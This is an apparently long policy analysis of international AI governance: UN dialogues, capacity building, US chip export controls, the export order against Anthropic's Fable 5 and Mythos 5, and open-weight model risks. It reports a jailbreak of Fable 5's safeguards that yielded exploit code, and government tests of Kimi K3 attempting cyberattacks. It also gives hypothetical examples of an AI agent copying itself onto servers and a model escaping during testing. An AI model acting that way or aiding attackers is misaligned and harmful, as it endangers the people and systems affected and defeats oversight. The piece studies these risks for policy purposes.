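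The G7 has been less demanding. Its leaders discussed sharing information on incidents at a lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies at Évian in June 2026. They adopted nine declarations there, including one on protecting children online. None of the leaders' texts mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's framework for developers to report how they manage risks, although officials had updated it a month before.

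Among the laboratories, Anthropic has had the most open conflict with its government over safeguards. The National reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to remove protections from its technology. Laboratories have mixed motives for warning about their own models, since a warning also advertises the product's power and strict rules can be harder on smaller rivals. In this case, though, Anthropic lost a large customer because of its position.

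Independent researchers do not sell such a product. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that outsiders can see little of how laboratories manage risks internally, beyond what the companies publish. Most agreed that the world needs independent evaluators as well as government institutes. One found the risks more alarming after a test of OpenAI's unreleased models led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

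### What the West has offered developing countries

Western governments have announced several capacity-building programmes, some of them before China's offers of 2024.

| Offer | Main backers | Sum announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development, November 2023 | Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others | £80 million | Research laboratories, regulation and language technology, mainly in Africa |
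| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, September 2024 | The US State Department and eight American companies | More than $100 million | Access to models and computing power, training, local data |
| Current AI, February 2025 | France, foundations and companies | $400 million at launch | Public-interest AI, including open data and tools |
| Pax Pass, June 2026 | The United States | $50 million | Faster and safer shipment of AI goods through Panama |

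These sums cover different kinds of support. AI for Development is the closest to ordinary aid and had verifiable targets, such as at least eight AI laboratories at African universities. Much of the American partnership consisted of pledges by companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Giving away credits for its own cloud service costs a company less than their stated value and brings in possible customers, just as a Chinese company might gain from sponsoring a training centre. Current AI supports public-interest projects in general, so only part of its money will reach developing countries.

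The EU's contribution is the hardest to count because its overseas investment scheme, Global Gateway, has a single target for digital, transport, energy, health and education projects. It set out to raise up to €300 billion for them by 2027.

The table includes Pax Pass only because the United States funds it from foreign assistance. Helberg described it as a platform that checks cargo, uses AI to assess risk and speeds up trusted shipments, according to The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. On 1 July, the State Department invited bids for three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The project may improve Panama's customs systems, but it does not teach government bodies such as health ministries to use or test AI models. Helberg also announced a Foundry School with Stanford University, which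 will begin with seminars on advanced manufacturing.

Some American support has lapsed. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. At the start of 2026 it left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defences, and the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes digital human rights. Basu adds that the State Department, which launched the 2024 partnership, has cut funding and staff for its cyber diplomacy. The companies could still honour their pledges without the department, but they would have less reason to coordinate them.

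Chinese and Western offers can be compared only roughly, because Beijing has promised training places and Western backers have promised money. If each place costs $20,000, a generous guess, Xi's 5,000 places would cost $100 million over five years, about the same as either the British-led programme or the American partnership. The two Western pledges total about $200 million, less than 60% of the UN's lowest estimate of what capacity building needs in a single year, and China's offer also falls well short of that estimate.

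The larger transfers may be happening outside these programmes. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that China has built more capacity through its open-weight models than through its diplomatic commitments. They also noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where American products were too expensive or hard to obtain.

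## Whether a development agenda displaces safety work or supports it

Between 2024 and 2026, frontier risk dropped out of the main AI summit texts while access to AI became their leading subject. One may have pushed out the other, since diplomats have limited time, a text that everyone must approve can hold only so many demands, and money spent on data centres cannot also pay for safety testing. But the American government changed its priorities in the same years, so the timing alone proves little. The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 is a better test, because both subjects were on its agenda and the organisers had asked governments and others beforehand what mattered most to them.

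### What the consultation before Geneva measured

*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, covers more than 1,500 submissions. Only governments put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical and cultural effects. ITU gave no percentages and did not say how many governments replied, so the size of capacity building's lead among governments is unknown.

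Respondents did not have to put anything in order. The submission from the OECD (2026) reproduces the form, on which they could choose up to four of seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity building
- AI's effects on society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, and its technical implications
- national rules that work together across borders
- human rights
- human oversight, transparency and accountability
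- open software, data and models.

The UN's ranking is therefore probably based on how often each group chose each theme, and a government could choose both capacity building and safety. For example, if 55 of 60 governments chose capacity building and 52 chose safety, capacity building would rank first even though nearly nine in ten chose safety.

The wording of the question also matters, because respondents had to name their priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A government with no frontier developer on its territory can start training its own officials next year, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in California. It might therefore leave the safety box empty even if it thinks the subject is important.

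Respondents also selected themselves, because the United Nations invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society to send in their views rather than drawing a sample. A campaign group that follows AI policy full time can fill in a long form more easily than a ministry where two people handle all digital matters. So neither the governments nor the other groups that responded necessarily represent those that did not.

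Finally, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers everything from a faulty chatbot to a biological weapon. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) asks for human control of AI, due diligence, legal liability and "no nonsense" about AI itself as an existential threat. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) requests red lines for practices that endanger human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. Both respondents want AI to be safer, but neither request is mainly about pathogens or loss of control. The ranking doesn't show that governments reject safety or that everyone else wants controls on frontier AI.

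The OECD's answers illustrate that a choice of boxes reveals little. It explained its selection mostly in terms of trustworthy AI and common definitions, but further down the form it wrote that governance gaps in many emerging and developing economies are closely linked to a lack of connectivity, data, skills, computing power, policy tools and finance. On that view, a government that asks for capacity building may be asking for the means to make AI safe.

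### Where the co-chairs found agreement

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at New York University. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

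- AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be part of the whole AI life cycle.
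- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

None of the four areas of agreement mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The omission is more striking because safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. The co-chairs found agreement on the other three themes (opportunities, the AI divide and human rights), but their fourth area of agreement is about international cooperation in general.

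The full 18-page summary also describes the discussions. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as the AI divide, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and cooperation. Severe risk is not on that list either. If the summary mentions it elsewhere, that would show that somebody raised the subject, but not that delegations agreed on it.

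A lack of meeting time does not explain this result. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the session on the AI divide was scheduled for two hours at the same time as the session on AI's opportunities, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The recording of the safety session in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* lasts almost three hours. Tanner and colleagues write that participants in the Brookings discussion later that month also thought the UN scientific panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity building into safety and security.

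Child protection may have competed more strongly for attention than development did. The Center on International Cooperation singles it out among the summary's themes. In Geneva, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules, according to the United Nations' published text of his speech. Companies would accept independent oversight and test any system that children can access, prevent and report sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human support.

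This is safety work, and delegates could agree on it easily because no government defends the harms in question and the rules apply to products already on sale. Controls on frontier AI, by contrast, would restrict a few powerful companies, most of them in two countries, because of harms that have mostly not happened yet. Proposals for such controls have to compete with easier safety subjects as well as requests for computing power.

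Development could still plausibly displace frontier risk at the UN, because diplomats who need unanimous support tend to focus on topics where they can reach agreement. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, says that statements in Geneva offered very little on a forum to stop AI from endangering peace or security. It suggests that universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern the conditions of that access, is one theme that "could actually deliver some commitments." The Center on International Cooperation similarly warns that a universal process may struggle to get past the lowest common denominator.

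That pressure will be greater at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, when the co-chairs must look for common understandings as well as summarise. It will take place back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, so many of the delegates are likely to be development specialists. But the new co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Between them, their governments have reasons to care about both development and frontier risk. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers wrote the most detailed summit text on frontier risk, and Saint Kitts and Nevis is a small island state that would need outside help to test a model.

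### Money and officials' time

Competition for money is so far mostly hypothetical, because the Dialogue has no fund to divide. CCG, a research centre at a Delhi law university, and GNI, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, asked the UN in their submission to create dedicated funding for capacity building (CCG and GNI, 2026). If a donor set up such a fund with a fixed budget, money spent on farming software would not be available for model testing. But at present, aid ministries usually pay for training abroad, while technology or security ministries pay for safety institutes at home, so cutting one budget would not automatically increase the other.

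Officials already have little time. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that policymakers in their part of Asia are struggling just to keep up with foreign AI technology, and that discussion of catastrophic and existential risk there has barely progressed.

This is the clearest evidence that something is crowding out frontier risk in developing countries. But Bąk and colleagues describe a shortage of capacity. An office with three people will deal with this month's procurement contract before it considers a possible catastrophe, whether or not China has proposed an action plan. With ten people, it might assign one to severe risk. Capacity building would then increase attention to severe risk, as long as the new staff did not all work on adoption.

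### What a study of 15 AI bodies can show

The most systematic comparison of China's programme with Western ones appears to support the idea of two opposed agendas. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded 15 international instruments and institutions from their public documents. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they finished their draft in June, before any state had signed the WAICO agreement.

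The researchers scored each body from 0 to 2 on how much it emphasises closing the global divide in AI. Of the eight Western and like-minded bodies, the Seoul summit and the Global Partnership on AI scored 1, and the other six, including the Bletchley summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and the EU's AI Act, scored 0. Six of the remaining seven bodies scored 2, among them WAICO, the African Union's strategy, and the UN's Dialogue and Scientific Panel, which the researchers counted as one body. The seventh, a guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, scored 1.

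This is useful evidence for China's complaint that Western-led bodies neglected development. But it describes founding documents, and later work can differ. The OECD, for example, scores 0 based on its 2019 principles, but in 2026 it told the UN it was preparing a policy toolkit with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The researchers then placed each body on a scale from rights and safety to sovereignty and development, using this formula:

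orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each of the five terms is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much emphasis the body gives it, and the result can range from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act has the lowest score in the sample, −2.0, and WAICO and a BRICS statement have the highest, +2.0.

Working through some invented bodies shows what the formula does with safety and development:

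| Invented body | Sovereignty | Development | Openness | Rights | Safety | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on safety only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Strong on development only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Strong on both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong on neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong on all five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The scale cannot show whether safety and development conflict, because Guey and colleagues' formula subtracts one from the other. A body that works hard on both scores in the middle, the same as one that ignores both. A body that gives full emphasis to all five terms in the formula scores on the development side, because three terms count toward development and only two count against it.

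The UN's Dialogue and Panel illustrate the problem. Their orientation is 0.0, although they have the highest possible score for development. They would get that result with full marks for development, openness, rights and safety and none for sovereignty, but several other combinations would also produce it. The published table gives only the total for each body, though the data behind it have been released.

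One could test for displacement by scoring safety and development separately and checking whether bodies that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. A negative relationship in this sample would still be weak evidence, because Guey and colleagues picked prominent cases from four blocs (Western, universal, regional and China-led), and some clustering follows from that selection. Comparing the same body over time would be better, since a new organisation that concentrates on development need not reduce the safety work of an older one.

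The individual scores are also uncertain. The researchers did not formally test whether different people reading the same documents separately would give the same scores. They acknowledge that readers may disagree over particular cases and call such a test a natural next step. Changing the score for one term by half a point would move the UN off the midpoint. WAICO's score may also need revision, because it is based on the organisation's proposed design, and the later treaty includes a purpose on AI's risks. However, WAICO's later roster fits the researchers' prediction that it would attract mostly developing countries.

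### Safety work that needs local capacity

The argument that development supports safety starts from each country's need to govern AI for itself. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel treats the ability to govern AI, along with infrastructure and talent, as part of the AI divide. Bąk and colleagues call capacity building "the foundation of AI governance". They say a country needs people including regulators, judges, auditors, procurement officials and incident responders, as well as tools such as language-specific tests.

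Much of this capacity would serve both everyday safety and frontier risk. The examples here are invented:

| Local capacity | Use in ordinary product safety | Use against frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| People who test models in local languages | Finding that a health chatbot gives wrong doses in Hausa | Finding that a model refuses to help with a pathogen in English but helps in Hausa |
| An office that collects incident reports | Noticing that a loan system rejects nearly everyone in one district | Noticing that an AI agent has copied itself onto a local company's servers |
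| A cyber response team | Blocking automated fraud | Helping a power company to repair a flaw before an AI-assisted attack |
| A public health laboratory | Checking an AI tool's diagnoses against its own results | Identifying an unusual outbreak early, whatever caused it |

Language testing has the widest benefit. If a model's safeguards fail in Hausa, anyone with translation software can exploit the gap, so testers in Kano who find it also protect people in London and Shanghai. Western governments therefore have a selfish reason to pay for such testers, which they do not have for most aid projects.

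Incident reporting works in a similar way. If the same AI agent misbehaves in five countries and only two of them keep records, investigators may mistake a pattern for two isolated accidents. The OECD has written a common definition of an AI incident and a framework for reporting one, which a small office could adopt instead of designing its own. It warns that differences in definitions and reporting requirements can make efforts to reduce risk less effective. The office would still need people to recognise incidents, gather the facts and persuade companies to talk.

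Cyber defence is often limited by how quickly an organisation can act on a warning. Tanner and colleagues write that in June 2026 Trump ordered the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help industry and critical infrastructure operators find and patch software flaws. A foreign power company would gain little from a warning about such a flaw if its government had no team to pass it on and the company had no engineer to install the patch. These staff shortages become more dangerous if AI lets attackers find flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

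Biosecurity depends even less on AI expertise. If a developer's safeguards fail, or a group uses a model that never had any, doctors and laboratories would have to notice any resulting outbreak, identify the pathogen and share what they found. Health budgets would usually pay for their training, which would be worthwhile even if no model ever helped anyone make a weapon.

Local capacity helps countries detect problems and limit the damage, but it doesn't give them control over the developer. Testers in Nairobi will usually see a model only after its release. If they find that it gives dangerous instructions, they can tell the company and publish a warning, but Kenya cannot make an American or Chinese laboratory withdraw it worldwide. If a frontier system is dangerous before release, for example because it escapes during a test, testers in most countries would have no role.

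Not everything called capacity building supports safety work. A national data centre makes people safer only if someone uses part of it to run tests, and a course on buying office software does not prepare a regulator to question a frontier developer.

### What existing programmes teach

Most existing programmes that teach AI safety deal with ordinary risks rather than frontier ones. The OECD's forthcoming toolkit will help governments apply its AI principles, with guidance that fits their resources and priorities. Its online catalogue already has more than 1,000 tools and methods for making AI safer or more trustworthy, some of them open source. These would help a ministry check a benefits system for bias or draw up a purchasing rule, but they are not primarily about weapons or loss of control.

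Rights groups want the training to cover human rights as well. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* from Geneva recommends that states commit to building technical, institutional and human rights capacity, with civil society taking part. Human rights training is a sensible safeguard for any testing programme, because a regulator who understood due process would be less likely to use "safety" as an excuse for censorship. That training alone would not teach the regulator to recognise a dangerous capability.

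AI Safety Connect deals more directly with frontier risk. It holds international meetings every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, and runs exercises to build capacity and trust, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. At one of its sessions, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, discussed how states that do not build frontier AI can influence its safety. Such meetings can give officials contacts and an understanding of the problem, but cannot replace months of practice in running tests.

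At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues report that it called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarking resources. The initiative goes further towards practical testing than most of China's diplomatic texts, and it concerns general-purpose models rather than single applications.

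Whether it will address severe risk is unclear. "Evaluation" can mean measuring how well a model writes code or summarises a medical record, and Tanner and colleagues mention no tests for biological misuse or loss of control. Participants in the Brookings discussion said the risk categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) already appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed over whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work).

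Another reason open programmes lean towards product safety is that organisations worldwide can pool its tests much more easily than tests for dangerous capabilities. A test for biased hiring can go on a public website, but a realistic test of whether a model helps with a pathogen contains questions, and sometimes correct answers, that could help an attacker. Its owners therefore have good reason to keep it private.

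Trainers can avoid part of this problem by teaching testing methods separately from sensitive content. They could openly teach people how to design a test, run it on an open-weight model, measure the error and write up the result, using harmless questions. A smaller group of vetted testers could then work with the sensitive material. The Chinese academy could run the open training without asking any government to reveal secrets, and officials from developing countries who took part could request that training specifically.

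## Where wider access and catastrophic-risk controls conflict

Wider access to some AI technology might make a catastrophe more likely, though teaching officials to test AI models does not. Governments and companies limit who can buy the most advanced chips and who can use the strongest closed models, which developers run on their own servers and offer over the internet. Nobody can impose such limits on an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

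### How American chip controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. They apply above certain performance levels to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a briefing for lawyers, a seller now needs a licence to ship covered GPUs to almost anyone in about 45 countries. The seller also needs a licence to ship them anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or one of about 20 other places, including Russia and Iran.

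Chinese companies could get around these rules because data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and rented them out over the internet. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

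BIS tried to close this gap with a rule it released on 16 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to supply a data centre if it knows the centre will give companies from China and the other restricted places more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations. TechCrunch put this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. If a data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knew it needed a licence.

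The same rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list of countries where shipments to buyers need a license. BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that someone passes the chips on to a forbidden buyer. All five countries belong to the Group of 77. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have signed the WAICO agreement, but Singapore was listed despite its partnership with Washington as a founder of Pax Silica. The United Arab Emirates, another Pax Silica member, gets easier terms because BIS presumes it will approve most sales there.

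In the five new countries, BIS exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. Suppose a university in São Paulo wants to buy a cluster of covered GPUs, while an American cloud company wants to build a data centre nearby. The university's supplier has to apply for a licence, but the cloud company only has to report, and can then rent its machines to the university. Researchers would get computing power either way, but if they rent it, an American company sets the price and can end the service.

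### What the controls are for and why China objects

American officials have justified chip controls on military, competitive and safety grounds, and have not always separated these reasons. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip sales and controlled exports of model weights. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said it would protect against "the national security risks associated with AI" and keep the best technology from foreign adversaries, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, said the rule would do nothing for American security. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

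The competitive purpose is easier to see in the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The Associated Press describes the ban as an attempt to keep an edge in the contest for AI leadership (*Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, carried by ETV Bharat, 2026). BIS gave a narrower reason for its November rule, to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions.

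China calls the controls discriminatory because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. A Shanghai firm that makes software for reading X-rays faces the same licence requirement as a supplier to the Chinese army. The strength of this complaint depends on the purpose of the controls. A government that wants to deny computing power to an opposing army has to treat countries differently. For a government that wants to reduce frontier risk, nationality is a poor guide to danger, since a careful laboratory in Shanghai could be less dangerous than a careless one in California.

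One BIS exception weakens the charge of economic warfare. Data centres may serve Chinese companies without the new licence if the computing power runs only "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for users. Those systems are profitable, so the exception suggests that BIS is more concerned about advanced AI than about Chinese online commerce.

### Whether chip controls reduce frontier risk

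Chip controls might reduce frontier risk by delaying Chinese developers, which would give other countries more time to prepare for the capabilities of Chinese models. They might also limit how many copies of a dangerous model someone in a restricted country could run at once. There is some evidence of a delay. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, says export controls have kept Chinese developers off the cutting edge. DeepSeek, one of those developers, estimates that it is three to six months behind the strongest models.

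That is a short delay after four years of controls, although nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Some restricted chips may also have reached China. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow exporters to sell to China. The claim comes from an unconfirmed social media post, so it is weak evidence. After the 2022 controls, China also pushed harder for technological self-sufficiency, which could make later controls less effective.

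The controls contain no safety condition, which is a bigger problem for the safety argument. A Chinese laboratory would get no more chips if it let foreign experts test its models, and an American laboratory could skip testing without losing access to any. The models that perform best in government cyber tests are American, and chip controls do not restrict them. On this evidence, the controls mainly slow a rival, with some safety benefit as a side effect. That benefit could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the extra months to repair their software. BIS could get more safety from the same policy by offering licences to laboratories that met testing requirements, which would also make chips something to bargain over.

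### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the use of a model rather than to the chips behind it. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, who used it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit such flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through the project.

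Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that to comply it had to disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so Americans lost access too. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

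Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Lutnick's letter instead cited the danger that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, gives a third explanation from a single unnamed source, who said officials partly suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

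All three accounts could be true, but none is a reason for a bank in Toronto to lose access. A faulty safeguard needs repair whoever the customer is, and a stolen account calls for better security. The flaw may also have been minor. With the Amazon method, users could get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and found they could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, though other testers could check it.

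The government relaxed the order on 26 June, letting approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All of those organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

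Before the reversal, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Those interests are broader than safety, and his statement would give a foreign customer little idea of how to avoid the next order.

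The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users from specific countries, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable's users receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code.

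The Commerce Department might reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. However, BIS has said that potential access alone to a technology is not a release. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

### Who lost access and how they reacted

The order affected Chinese users least, because Anthropic already did not offer its models in China. The foreign customers it hurt most were in friendly or neutral countries. After weeks of negotiation, the EU received an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days. Chatham House points out that limits on foreign access also shut out AI safety institutes abroad. The order excluded Britain's institute, which had helped make Fable 5 safer by helping to test its safeguards before release.

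Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the case a lesson in relying too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called the American action "strictly nationalist" in some regards, the Grenada Chronicle reported. He led talks at the G7 summit in Évian on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

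The order also revived debate about "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes that reaction in India as well as Europe. The reaction strengthened an existing trend. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts 46 countries that were already paying for about 135 such projects in 2026.

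Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance damaged foreign trust in American technology companies. He thinks the Anthropic order could do similar harm and undercut the administration's programme to export American AI. The damage from 2013 persisted after the reforms, so the quick reversal in June may not restore confidence.

Chinese companies and commentators took advantage of the order. Zhipu, which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 around the same time, wrote that a few rules should not be able to withdraw frontier intelligence "at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics.

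Access and safety do conflict for Mythos 5. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, so putting it on general sale would be reckless. Nationality is a crude test for deciding who may use it, because it would exclude a Japanese cyber defender and admit an American criminal. Project Glasswing used a better test when it chose organisations based on the systems they protect.

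A trusted-partner scheme could follow the same method, but the talks at Évian were among rich countries. Chatham House expects talk of such a scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without. A bank in Nairobi may run much of the same software as a bank in Toronto. If only the Toronto bank can use the model to search that software for flaws, criminals will have more reason to attack the one in Nairobi. Admitting national cyber response teams from developing countries would narrow the gap without making the model public.

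### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

China describes itself as a provider of international public goods in AI. Its open-weight models fit the economic definition of a public good well, because one country's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, and it is hard to prevent anyone, including criminals, from using them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The company permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model to private machines and redistribute it. Anthropic gave every Fable 5 user a new filter within three weeks. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a safer version just as quickly, but people could keep using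 the old one.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released online on 16 July 2026, is the clearest recent example of this conflict. A week later, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

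K3 was weaker on a test of writing code to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either kind of test. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, which complicates the comparison because the public versions would have refused more. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the single success suggests danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a well-defended bank.

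Moonshot had planned to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the results came out. Callahan (2026) later reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the release had gone ahead. The case shows that outsiders can test a model after it launches online and before its weights are released. Such testing reduces risk only if a bad result can delay the release, and no international rule requires such a delay.

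Some models have weak safeguards on biology as well as cyberattacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, which suggests developers can make some progress. But it added that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

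### How far open models trail

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. It compared each with older closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | 70 short cyber tasks | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
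| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. In the network attack, DeepSeek did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI treats its network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skills or because it could not follow a long plan.

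However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate does not cover biology or loss of control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on outside data and is not limited to cyber, estimates the general gap at a similar four to eight months.

For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models in cyber capabilities, so the gap seems to have narrowed, but it may widen again. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. K3, which came out three months later and was not part of the estimate, was still well behind the leading models.

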